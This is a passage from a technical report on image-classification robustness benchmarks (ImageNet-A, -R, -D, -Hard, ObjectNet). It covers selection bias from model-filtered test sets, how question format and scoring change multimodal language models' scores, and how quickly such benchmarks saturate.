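| All 66 | 1,892 | 7% | 41 | 25% |

A label counts as confirmed if two separate relabelling efforts agree that the image shows only the labelled object. In the middle row, accuracy fell by 57 points on all the selected images but by only 35 on the selected images with confirmed labels. Bad or ambiguous labels therefore account for a large part of the drop, and the rest comes from images that were also hard for models trained in quite different ways. ImageNetV2 gave almost the same result, with average accuracy of 72% on the whole set, 23% on the selected images and 45% on those with confirmed labels.

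Strict selection is an inefficient way to find such images, though. A benchmark builder wants photographs that have a correct label, show a single labelled object and contain nothing that any network named correctly. Of the photographs that all 66 networks got wrong and whose labels could be judged, only 11% met all three criteria.

### Models that fail on different images

Higher scores from newer models may not show progress, because those models may simply make different mistakes. The strength of this objection depends on how much errors overlap between types of model.

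*Beyond accuracy* (2020) measures the overlap with a statistic called error consistency:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which two models are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given their accuracies. For two equally accurate models, κ equals ρ in the formula above. The paper found that κ was generally very high between standard networks trained on ImageNet, so a set built from one such network's mistakes would be hard for the others too.

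Changing the training data reduces the overlap in two models' errors more than changing the network's design. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), error consistency across five test sets ranged from 0.56 to 0.74 for two ImageNet networks with different designs. For two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.67 and was lower than the first pair's on every set.

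*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 models, most with ImageNet accuracies between 74% and 78%. The more two models differed in training method and data, the less their errors overlapped. ResNet-50 scored 76.5% and ALIGN, an image-text model from Google, scored 75.5%, but combining their predictions gave 83.4%.

That combined score can be used to estimate the selection effect for a real pair of models. The combination scored 6.9 points higher than ResNet-50, which misclassified 23.5% of the images. Unless the combination correctly classified many images that both models had missed, ALIGN must have been right on at least 29% of ResNet-50's mistakes. On a benchmark made of those mistakes, ResNet-50 would score zero and ALIGN at least 29%, although ALIGN was slightly less accurate overall.

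There is little evidence on newer models. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) found that ordinary classifiers still had similar error patterns on pictures whose shape and texture suggest different objects. Classifiers built from image generators such as Imagen made different errors, which were more like people's. Li and colleagues included more recent models but compared their errors with people's, not with one another's. The search found no published figures for how much the errors of SigLIP or current multimodal language models overlap with CLIP's.

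### Is a selected set fair to the models that selected it?

Language researchers have studied this question more directly. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 language models to filter four language-understanding test sets. They trained many simple classifiers on the filtering model's internal representation of the questions, removed the questions that these classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process.

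As with Guo's photographs, the filtered sets were harder for nearly every model, not just the one used for filtering. Filtering with a stronger model made them harder still. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

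But filtering disadvantaged the selecting model most. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking on sets filtered with that same pretrained model, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of selecting model. Some of that change is noise, because a few questions can reorder models that all score close to chance. Phang and colleagues also found that filtering favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed. They advise against using the selecting model to measure how hard a set is.

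They suggest that selecting images with several different models might spread the disadvantage more evenly, though it would still favor images with disputed labels. ImageNet-D used four models, but three were from the CLIP family.

Image benchmarks also put the models used to select their images at a disadvantage. CLIP ViT-L/14, which was used to select images for ImageNet-Hard, came last of the 103 classifiers that Guo tested on it, and ResNet-50, which was used for ImageNet-A, came last on that benchmark. Correcting ImageNet-Hard's labels raised CLIP only to 98th. Guo also suggests, without having tested it, that the wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard lower the scores of image-text models most because one of these models was used to select the images.

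It is harder to tell whether ImageNet-D's image selection put models related to CLIP at a disadvantage. They scored higher than the supervised networks at release, but their lead may have been even larger on the unselected pool. Without the other models' scores on that pool, we can't tell how much of the lead the selection removed.

### An experiment that would settle it

To test whether a newer model recognizes images better or only makes different mistakes, researchers could score the older and newer models on a random sample of the unselected pool, then build two selected sets, one from each model's mistakes. People would have to check the labels of all three sets in the same way, because a few wrong labels can greatly affect the results when models get only 5% of images wrong.

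The formula for models with unequal error rates shows what to expect. If A's error rate is a and B's is b, then

P(B wrong, given that A is wrong) = b + ρ√[b(1 − b)(1 − a) / a]

The table uses ρ = 0.40 and makes A the older model.

| Test | B errs differently but as often | B errs less often |
|---|---|---|
| A on the random sample | 95% | 95% |
| B on the random sample | 95% | 98% |
| B on A's mistakes | 57% | 74% |
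| A on B's mistakes | 57% | 34% |

A high score for B on A's mistakes is compatible with either explanation, and ImageNet-D has so far provided only this kind of result. Testing on the random sample and the set built from B's mistakes would distinguish between the two explanations. With 5,000 images in the random sample, a difference of three points would be far larger than expected by chance. In practice, each set of mistakes should come from several models in one family, and some models from neither family should be tested on both sets as a control.

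*AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) describes a similar check on an automatically generated test of code security. Its developers built 40 more test scenarios with a different group of models, then compared both groups with models that had helped build neither set. The rankings on the two sets had a correlation above 0.9, and neither group showed a systematic bias on its own scenarios. That is encouraging, but those models helped write the tests. ImageNet-D's images were kept because its surrogate models got them wrong, which is much more likely to put those models at a disadvantage.

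This kind of check is possible only while the models used for selection are still available. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports that the developers of TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods, filtered part of it with a version of GPT-3 that is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the original selection. Related GPT-3 models do significantly better on the unfiltered part. ImageNet-D's selection should still be repeatable, because the weights of its image generator and all four surrogates are public.

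## Can scores of multimodal language models be compared with the scores at release?

Scores of multimodal language models usually can't be compared with the scores at release unless the later test asks the same question, offers the same options and scores the answers in the same way. For example, in ImageNet-D's release results from March 2024, a CLIP model scored 22% when choosing from a list of class names, and LLaVA-NeXT scored 73% when choosing between two class names. A single curve through both scores would show a rise of 51 points, although both come from the same paper.

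Zhang and colleagues gave the language models only two options because a free answer may not contain any of the benchmark's class names. This made the answers easy to score but the question much easier than the classifiers' task.

### Correcting for guessing

Suppose a model knows the answer for a share k of the images and guesses evenly among n options on the rest. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / n

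Solving for k gives the chance-corrected accuracy, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect answers:

k = (accuracy − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

Corrected for guessing between two options, MiniGPT-4's 71.96% on ImageNet-D becomes (0.7196 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.44. LLaVA's 49.65% becomes −0.01, which is no better than guessing. The correction hardly changes the classifiers' scores. CLIP ViT-B/16's 21.90% becomes 0.21 if the model chose among the set's 113 classes and 0.22 if it chose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

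The table assumes that the language models also had two options on ImageNet and that CLIP had 113.

| Model | Original gap (points) | ImageNet, corrected | ImageNet-D, corrected | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 46.05 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| LLaVA | 29.67 | 0.59 | −0.01 | 0.59 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 16.81 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17.13 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (13B language model) | 13.93 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.28 |

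The correction doubles every language model's gap. LLaVA seemed to lose much less accuracy than CLIP, but after the correction it loses more.

The corrected scores still aren't equivalent to scores on the full list, because the formula assumes that a model that can't identify an image picks each option equally often. ImageNet-D's wrong option was the class that CLIP ViT-L/14 had wrongly chosen, so that model would score 0% on the two-option question. Its corrected score would be −1, which can't be the share of images it identifies.

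If a model makes different mistakes from CLIP's, its two-option score probably overstates how well it would do on the full list. Such a model may rule out "tennis racket" without being able to pick "plunger" from a long list. If it ranks class names consistently, its full-list score can't be higher than its two-option score and could be far lower.

Chance correction also makes no difference to the share of headroom closed when both scores come from the same question format. It stretches the gaps between the later score, the release score and the ceiling by the same factor, which cancels out. When the formats differ, the correction isn't enough to make the scores comparable.

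### How much the wrong options matter

Kisel and colleagues tested how the wrong options in multiple-choice questions affect models' scores, using 625 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class. Each question had four options. The three wrong ones were either random classes, classes with similar names according to the language model BERT, or classes that the supervised network EVA-02 tends to confuse with the correct one. The researchers also gave the models all 1,000 class names at once. The scores below use ImageNet's original labels.

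| Model | Random classes | Similar names | Classes EVA-02 confuses | All 1,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.3% | 88.6% | 79.9% | 42.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.6% | 92.7% | 83.7% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.3% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 74.7% |

With random wrong options, all four models score above 99% and differ by less than half a point, so the test looks saturated. The same models differ by 32 points on the same photographs when the full list is used.

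Scores still differ between formats after correcting for guessing. GPT-4o's 90.7% on the hardest four-option questions falls to 88%, which is still 13 points above its score on the full list. For LLaVA-OneVision, the difference is about 31 points.

Options with similar names aren't always hard to tell apart. The options selected with BERT for "computer keyboard" include "typewriter keyboard" and "laptop computer", which could easily mislead a model, but those for "lens cap" are "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", which don't look like a lens cap.

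Multiple choice can also hide wrong labels. According to the new annotations, the original label is wrong for 55 of the 625 photographs, and another 33 show no ImageNet object. With random wrong options, GPT-4o still picked the original label 99.6% of the time, which must include nearly all of these 88 photographs. It was probably choosing the least bad of four wrong answers. A multiple-choice score can therefore be well above the maximum that label errors would allow on the full list.

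More plausible wrong answers also lower scores on questions that require more than naming an object. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoConverter, which uses several copies of GPT-4o to propose, criticise and revise wrong answers. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, four models averaged 46.0% accuracy with wrong answers generated from a simple prompt, 41.8% with the original human-written ones and 40.7% with AutoConverter's.

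But making the options as hard as possible would be a mistake. When Zhang, Su and colleagues removed the step that repairs faulty questions, average accuracy fell further, to 37.8%, but their rating for whether a question has exactly one correct answer also fell, from 4.69 to 4.28 out of 5. Some of the "wrong" answers were presumably defensible. The same could happen on ImageNet-D if the wrong class that CLIP scores highest also appears in the picture.

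### Giving the model every class name

Putting the full list in the prompt most closely matches a classifier's task, but a language model can still give an answer that isn't on the list. Kisel and colleagues found that InternVL3.5 did so for 0.9% of photographs, GPT-4o for 5.3%, Qwen3-VL for 10.5% and LLaVA-OneVision for 26.8%.

Strict scoring counts all of these answers as wrong, but about a third of GPT-4o's used only words from a single class name, such as part of a longer name. Others named something real that has no ImageNet class. For example, GPT-4o answered "seagull" for a photograph originally labeled "breakwater".

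When a model gave an answer that was not on the list, Kisel and colleagues used a text encoder to turn the answer and all the class names into embeddings, then took the most similar name as the prediction. They used the same method for open answers, where the prompt contained no list. The table gives accuracy on all 31,250 photographs, first with the original labels and then with the corrected ones.

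| Model | Full list, strict | Full list, stray answers mapped | Open answer, mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% / 52.8% | 52.7% / 62.8% | 62.0% / 70.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% / 72.4% | 64.3% / 72.6% | 59.2% / 68.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% / 71.4% | 66.7% / 74.4% | 68.7% / 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 75.4% / 81.3% | 76.4% / 82.4% | 70.9% / 77.6% |

The format can change which model scores higher. On the original labels, InternVL3.5 beats LLaVA-OneVision by 21 points with the strict list but loses to it by 3 with open answers. A fifth model, PaliGemma 2, couldn't take a prompt as long as the full list. It scored 37.1% with open answers.

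Details that papers often leave out can matter just as much:

- Sending ten photographs per request instead of one lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 42.6% to 27.2%, but hardly affected GPT-4o or Qwen3-VL.
- Filling each request with photographs of one class raised GPT-4o from 75.8% to 86.0% and Qwen3-VL from 63.5% to 77.0%, because the models tended to repeat the same label. Anyone who sends a dataset in its stored order could do this by accident if the files are sorted by class.
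- Asking for a class number instead of a name lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 4 points, Qwen3-VL's by 16 and LLaVA-OneVision's by 35.

Repeating the test made little difference by comparison. GPT-4o's average over 31 runs on the 625 photographs had a 95% confidence interval of ±0.19 points.

### Scoring open answers

Open answers are closest to how people use these models, but scoring them requires deciding whether, for example, "sofa" matches "couch". Kisel and colleagues compared three text encoders for matching answers to class names, with and without placing the names in phrases such as "a photo of a". Qwen3-VL's accuracy on the same answers ranged from 57.7% to 68.7%, depending on the encoder and phrasing. Their main results use the best encoder for each model, so an evaluator who chose a different one would probably report lower scores.

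The open-answer results also contradict earlier work, which searched each answer for the exact class name and found that models always did worse without a list of classes. With the mapping, two of the four models in the table did better without one.

*On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (Conti, Mancini and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on ten datasets other than ImageNet by asking what type of object was in each image. It scored the answers in four ways. One checks whether the exact label appears in the answer, and another uses a small Llama language model to judge whether the answer is right. The third measures how similar the label is in meaning to the whole answer, and the fourth how similar it is to the closest part of the answer.

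On two datasets of common objects and places, Qwen2-VL 7B scored 46.4% by exact match and 78.7% when Llama graded the same answers. CLIP, choosing from a list, scored 76.4%, so Qwen2-VL was 30 points behind CLIP by exact match and 2 points ahead by Llama's grading.

Neither exact match nor Llama's judgement is reliable everywhere. On cars and aircraft, where labels specify details such as the vehicle's model, LLaVA-OneVision 7B scored 0.0% by exact match and 76.7% by Llama's judgement. Llama probably accepted general answers such as "car". Taken at face value, the higher score would mean that LLaVA-OneVision distinguishes kinds of car and aircraft far better than CLIP, which scored 51.7% when choosing from a list.

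Conti and colleagues also found that a more informative question helps. On specialised datasets, naming the kind of thing shown, as in "What type of flower is in this image?", instead of asking about an object turned an average of 12.5% of generic answers into specific ones. Simply adding "Be specific" made the answers worse.

Some apparent mistakes were correct descriptions of something else in the picture. Of the answers that failed on both correctness and similarity, 30% to 60% closely matched a tag that an image-tagging model gave the same image. The tagging model can be wrong too, but this overlap suggests that many errors come from accepting only one label per image.

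Automatic scoring can also create apparent progress. Zhang, Su and colleagues had two versions of GPT-4o, released about three months apart, grade the same answers from 12 models to open questions about images. The newer version gave scores about 6% higher. Both versions ranked the models in the same order, so either can be used to compare models tested together, but a new score can't be reliably compared with an old one if the grading version has changed.

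Exact-match scoring is stable over time but can be very inaccurate. On VQAv2, a set of short questions about photographs, GPT-4o scored 32% under the official word-matching rule and 88% after people corrected the scoring mistakes.

### Comparing language models with classifiers

In Kisel and colleagues' tests, correcting the labels raised the scores of multimodal language models more than those of other models. The five language models gained between 6.0 points (GPT-4o) and 10.8 (PaliGemma 2). Image-text models gained 3.0 to 4.1 points, and models that relied on ImageNet's labelled training photographs gained at most 1.4. GPT-4o trailed EVA-02, the best classifier tested, by 13.7 points with the original labels and 7.7 with the corrected ones.

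Part of these gains comes from the scoring rule. Kisel and colleagues counted every answer as correct on the 4.3% of photographs without any ImageNet object, which could raise a model's score by up to 4.3 points. Comparing a language model's score on the corrected labels with a classifier's score on the original labels would unfairly favor the language model.

The search found no scores for language models choosing from the full list of classes on the three newer sets, but some exist for older robustness tests. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) reports such scores for ImageNet and several of its variants. It compares them with the scores of OpenCLIP H, a large image-text model, and Model Soups ViT-G, a classifier made by averaging several trained networks.

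| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Soups ViT-G | 90.9% | 84.2% | 74.2% | Not reported |
| OpenCLIP H | 84.4% | 78.3% | 73.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 71.6% | 67.3% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8% | 75.8% | 69.4% | 55.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 54.5% | 57.4% | 40.8% |
| o4-mini | 55.9% | 47.0% | 45.2% | 37.2% |

None of the language models matched the specialists. GPT-4o's main disadvantage was on ordinary photographs, where the faulty labels lower its score most. Its score fell by 5.6 points on ImageNetV2, 9.9 on sketches and 14.7 on distorted photographs, slightly less than OpenCLIP H's in each case, so its lower scores on these variants don't mean that it is more sensitive to unusual images.

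Differences of a few points in this table are doubtful. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored a point higher on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, while both specialist models scored 6 to 7 points lower, so something in the set-up may have affected Gemini's scores.

The low scores for o4-mini are even harder to interpret because Ramachandran and colleagues sent 100 photographs per request. In a separate check on 500 photographs, o4-mini's accuracy fell sharply as the number per request grew. Two other OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3, did better with larger batches. On a sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they scored about 78%, close to GPT-4o's 77%.

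These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do. Format may affect newer models less, since GPT-4o was less sensitive than LLaVA-OneVision to most of the changes, but nobody appears to have tested this on the three newer robustness sets.

### What a later score must state

Before anyone sets a later score beside a release score, its publisher should state at least the following:

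- the exact model version, the wording of the question, and the number and order of images per request
- how many options the model had, and how the tester chose the wrong ones
- how answers outside the list counted, including the version of any text encoder or judging model
- which labels counted as correct, and whether the test used every image in the set

For ImageNet-D, a later multimodal language model should answer the original two-option question with the same wrong classes. Testers can recreate those classes with CLIP ViT-L/14, which is public. A second run with all the class names would allow a comparison with the classifiers. The release results for ImageNet-Hard and PUG: ImageNet include no multimodal language models, so only a test with the full class list would be comparable.

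The tester should also rerun at least one of the models scored at release in the new set-up. If LLaVA-1.5 again scores about 72% on ImageNet-D's two-option question, a newer model's 85% probably reflects a real improvement. If LLaVA-1.5 now scores 80%, much of the apparent gain comes from the set-up.

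## How long does an image robustness benchmark stay useful?

Results on three well-known sets from 2019 and 2020 suggest that a robustness benchmark can go from very hard to nearly solved in about one and a half to three years. Zero-shot models passed 90% on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, toys and other renditions, within 17 months of its release, and on ImageNet-A within 34 months. No score found for ObjectNet has reached 90%. Most of the progress came from one change, training on web-scale data, so similar progress may not occur on newer sets whose images models trained that way had already misclassified.

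### Three score histories

ImageNet-A came out in July 2019. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and it scored 2.17% on the new benchmark. Most of the methods they tried for raising accuracy helped little. The best data augmentation method raised it to 7.3%, and pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images raised it to 11.41%. A vision transformer, then a new kind of network, reached 28.2%. They concluded that improving network design was more promising than adding data.

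ObjectNet followed in December 2019. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) reports that performance fell 40–45% compared with other benchmarks. ImageNet-R appeared in June 2020. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reports that ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of ImageNet-R pictures, compared with 7.9% of ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. With the best combination of augmentation methods, the error rate on ImageNet-R was still 53.2%.

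The table shows zero-shot scores since then, taken from Radford and colleagues, *EVA-CLIP-18B* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *Perception Encoder* (2025). *Perception Encoder* also lists scores for the Google models CoCa and LiT-22B and retests SigLIP 2.

| Date of model | Model | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | CLIP | 77.2% | 88.9% | 72.3% |
| May 2022 | CoCa | 90.2% | 96.5% | 82.7% |
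| February 2023 | LiT-22B | 90.1% | 96.0% | 87.6% |
| February 2024 | EVA-CLIP-18B | 87.3% | 95.7% | 82.2% |
| February 2025 | SigLIP 2 | 90.5% | 96.6% | 88.0% |
| April 2025 | Perception Encoder | 92.6% | 96.5% | 88.2% |

Another Google model, BASIC, had already reached 95.7% on ImageNet-R in late 2021.

Nobody has precisely measured the ceilings of these benchmarks, so the simplest measure of how long they lasted is the time it took to reach 90% of an assumed ceiling of 100%. By that measure, ImageNet-R lasted 17 months at most, and ImageNet-A 34. ObjectNet had lasted more than five years by April 2025. But if ObjectNet's true ceiling is 97% or lower, LiT-22B reached 90% of it in February 2023, a little over three years after ObjectNet's release. A lower ceiling is plausible because a few of the photographs can confuse people too, according to TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms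 need new benchmarks* (2019).

ImageNet-R has almost certainly saturated, since its top three models score within 0.1 points of each other at about 96.5%. On ImageNet-A, the best two models are still 2.1 points apart, more than four standard errors, although both score above the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people. On ObjectNet, the record rose by only 0.6 points in the two years after LiT-22B, which could be saturation or stagnation, depending on the highest achievable score.

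Although the top ObjectNet score has barely changed, there has been some progress in model size. Perception Encoder scores slightly higher than LiT-22B with an image network less than a tenth of the size (1.9 billion parameters, compared with 21.7 billion).

### Trained classifiers have a different history

Classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels scored higher than CLIP on ImageNet-A in 2021 but have improved more slowly since. The most recent scores come from *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2026), which fits a simple classifier to the image features of several networks. The figures for ViT-22B, a very large Google network, come from a slightly different procedure.

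| Date of results | Model | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | EfficientNet-L2 | 84.9% | 74.7% | 68.5% |
| March 2021 | Classifier on CLIP's features | 75.3% | 84.2% | 66.2% |
| February 2023 | ViT-22B | 83.8% | 94.3% | 74.3% |
| April 2026 | Classifier on DINOv3's features | 86.9% | 91.1% | 79.0% |
| April 2026 | Classifier on Perception Encoder's features | 89.0% | 92.2% | 80.2% |

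Mixing zero-shot scores with scores from trained classifiers would distort the history. Zero-shot models passed 80% on ObjectNet within two and a half years of its release, while the first trained classifier found above 80% came more than six years after release. Perception Encoder scores 8 points lower on ObjectNet with a trained classifier than it does zero-shot. The class names a model chooses from may explain part of this difference, because Radford and colleagues raised CLIP's ObjectNet score by 2.3 points when they gave it ObjectNet's class names instead of ImageNet's.

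ImageNet-A's very low starting score also depended partly on which models its developers tested. Facebook had already trained networks on about a billion Instagram images, and *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) tested them on ImageNet-A the month the benchmark came out. A refined version of one of these networks scored 68.4% in Radford and colleagues' comparison, so much of the rise from 2% needed no new invention. Similarly, SigLIP existed a year before ImageNet-D.

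### Why some sets lasted longer

ImageNet-R probably saturated first because the kinds of images it contains are common on the web. ImageNet's annotators were told to collect only photographs, so models trained on ImageNet had few examples of things like painted lighthouses or toy sharks. Radford and colleagues suggest that CLIP improved so much on ImageNet-R because its training data contained a lot of creative content.

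For ObjectNet, by contrast, workers took new photographs. These were newer than CLIP's training data, so Radford and colleagues could rule out any overlap. Using new photographs may keep a benchmark useful for longer, though three benchmarks are too few to establish that.

The history of these sets suggests that the newer ones should be close to solved by now, but only ImageNet-Hard has a published test recent enough to check. Three years and seven months after its release, the best score found was at most 75% of the ceiling, even using the lowest estimate of that ceiling. ImageNet-A had passed 90% by the same age. ImageNet-Hard therefore seems to be lasting longer than ImageNet-A did, although the test left out some strong models. The last scores found for ImageNet-D and PUG: ImageNet date from less than a year after each set's release, so they can't show how long either will last.

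Progress may be slower on ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-D than on the older sets. Web-scale training removed a weakness that the older sets had exposed. CLIP, which already had that training, helped select the images in both newer sets, so the same improvement can't happen again.

### What 60 text benchmarks add

The broadest evidence on how benchmarks age comes from text benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues calculated their saturation index for 60 of them and found high or very high saturation in 29. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. This trend wasn't statistically significant, but when they analysed many properties together, age and test size had the most consistent effects.

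Several popular safeguards made no clear difference:

- **Private test data:** private and public benchmarks had similar levels of saturation. Only 4 of the 60 were private, however, so even a sizeable benefit could have gone unnoticed.
- **Open answers:** the 31 benchmarks with open answers did no better than the 28 with fixed options.
- **Varied wording:** the 46 benchmarks whose questions don't follow a template were not significantly less saturated than the 14 whose questions do.

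Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable, but they were 16 months younger on average. Expert authorship is a more promising sign of durability, because benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

Larger test sets were less saturated, partly because the index is always lower for a larger test with the same spread of scores. Larger test sets are still useful, because more questions make it easier to tell similar models apart.

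Test size limits the differences a benchmark can detect for images just as it does for text. But the saturation rates Akhtar and colleagues report probably don't apply to images, because they excluded tests with images and many text benchmarks measure broad knowledge or reasoning instead of one specific weakness. Sample size is less of a problem for the older image sets. ImageNet-R has 30,000 pictures, enough to detect differences of about 0.3 points, and its top models still tie.

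The sample also provides little evidence about benchmarks that people stopped using. Each benchmark needed a reasonably current leaderboard, and those taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports. The study therefore measures saturation among benchmarks that remained popular, but most benchmarks may fall out of use for other reasons.

### Losing trust and falling out of use

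A benchmark can also stop being useful because people no longer trust its results. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. OpenAI found that the checks for many of the tasks models often failed rejected working solutions, and that scores increasingly reflected exposure to the material in training. Higher scores on such a test are weak evidence of greater ability, even if the best models are still far from 100%.

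Among the newer image sets, ImageNet-Hard is most at risk of becoming untrustworthy because of label errors. Guo's audit suggests that about a third of its labels are wrong. Relabelling can reverse part of the damage and make the set trustworthy again, but it rarely helps a benchmark on which the best models already get nearly everything right.

Third, a benchmark's useful life can end because researchers stop reporting scores on it, whether or not it is still hard. The main image classification results in four recent reports on image networks show which benchmarks remain in use. *SigLIP 2* (2025) covers fewer than the other three.

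| Report | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D, ImageNet-Hard or PUG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EVA-CLIP-18B* (February 2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *SigLIP 2* (February 2025) | No | No | Yes | No |
| *Perception Encoder* (April 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *DINOv3* (April 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Timing explains why *EVA-CLIP-18B* omits ImageNet-D, which came out a month later, but it doesn't explain the other absences. Whatever their difficulty, the older sets let developers compare a new model with years of published scores. A new set has few published scores, so developers have little reason to add more. ImageNet-D, ImageNet-Hard and PUG: ImageNet could therefore fall out of use without ever saturating.

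These four reports cover only image-text models and self-supervised encoders. The search found no similar count for reports on multimodal language models, and those reports may use different tests.

### How hard should a new test be?

El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a benchmark is already useless at launch if the best model scores 80% on it. They recommend that the best models start with scores between 0.1% and 10%. They draw on Ofir Press, the creator of SWE-bench, who suggests making questions so hard that a model three times as good as today's would still score zero.

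All three newer sets started higher, with the best scores at release ranging from 22% to 42% for models choosing among class names.

A benchmark with a low starting score has more room for improvement but doesn't always stay useful longer, as two older sets show. Scores on ImageNet-A started at about 2% and reached 90% in under three years. ObjectNet has stayed useful longer, even though its starting scores must have been well above 2%, since models lost less than half their usual performance on it.

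The rule is also harder to follow in image recognition than in programming. A programming test can use longer or more complicated tasks and check the answers by running the code. An image test can only use pictures that people can recognise, so the easiest way to get scores near zero is to keep only the pictures that models get wrong. That also collects pictures with wrong labels, as Guo found when he selected ImageNet photographs this way. Scores on such a set would start near zero and might stay there because the labels are wrong.

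A starting score of 20% to 40% with carefully checked labels therefore seems a better target for image tests than a score near zero. Developers should include the strongest available models of several kinds when measuring the starting score, or the test may be easier than it looks.

### What a nearly solved test is still good for

Developers can still use a test that no longer ranks the best models to detect when something breaks. El Filali and Bedar also make this point, despite their strict view of launch scores. If a language model loses 20 points on an old test after its developers change the training data, the drop matters more than the score. Akhtar and colleagues add that saturation can be good news, because if the test is valid, models have mastered the task.

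*Perception Encoder* shows how older robustness benchmarks can still help measure the effect of a change in training. Meta's researchers trained an image network further on captioned videos. As they added videos, accuracy rose by 1.6 points on ImageNet-A and 1.1 on ObjectNet, both older robustness benchmarks, but by only 0.3 to 0.5 on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, which contain ordinary photographs.

They also still separate small models, which matter for phones and other devices with limited computing power. In *Perception Encoder*'s comparison, the smallest versions of SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder score within 0.2 points of each other on ImageNet, but 55.0% and 62.4% on ImageNet-A. The original SigLIP of the same size scores 45.1% on ImageNet-A.

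Testing whether a model answers consistently can reveal further differences. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models the same questions in 24 forms, including paraphrases and versions with random added text. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by about one point in accuracy. But the larger model gave the same answer in every form on 78% of questions, and the smaller one did so on 56%.

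An image benchmark could use several crops of each picture, or several wordings of each caption, in the same way. That would give a set like ImageNet-R a second use without new images.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that robustness needs less separate attention because models become consistent once they master a task. Across their tests, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. Their argument is persuasive for small changes to a question's wording, but image recognition provides a strong counterexample for larger changes. In 2019, ordinary classifiers scored 90% or more on normal photographs of ImageNet-A's classes but about 2% on ImageNet-A. A regression check would miss this kind of failure unless its images covered it.

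Akhtar and colleagues recommend that developers decide in advance when they will revise, expand or retire a benchmark. Researchers could stop using ImageNet-R to rank the best models but keep it as a check on new ones. They could expand ObjectNet evaluations with images already in the dataset, because most evaluations use only the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet. Perception Encoder scores 88.2% on those classes and 79.0% on all 313.

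### Will some sets level off below their ceilings?

ImageNet-Sketch, an older benchmark made of drawings, may already be saturated. CoCa scored 77.6% on it in 2022, and in 2025 SigLIP 2 scored 77.4% and Perception Encoder 76.5%. Either progress has stalled or the highest achievable score is much lower than 100%, which is possible because drawings often omit the details that distinguish similar classes, such as breeds of dog.

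Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, studied the question more directly. They tested 26 multimodal language models from the InternVL and QwenVL families on four sets of questions about high-resolution images. To separate errors that shrink with scale from errors that don't, they fitted the formula

error = e∞ + A / N^α + B / R^β

Here N is the size of the language model and R is the number of pieces of image information it receives. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. As N and R grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, which leaves e∞, the error that scaling would not remove.

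The results for individual questions look discouraging. Zhao and colleagues followed each question across the sizes and image resolutions of a model series. In 30.7% of cases, average accuracy stayed below 20%. In these cases, the probability that the models gave to the right answer rose by only 1.4 points from the setting with the least computing to the one with the most, compared with 23.9 points for questions of medium difficulty.

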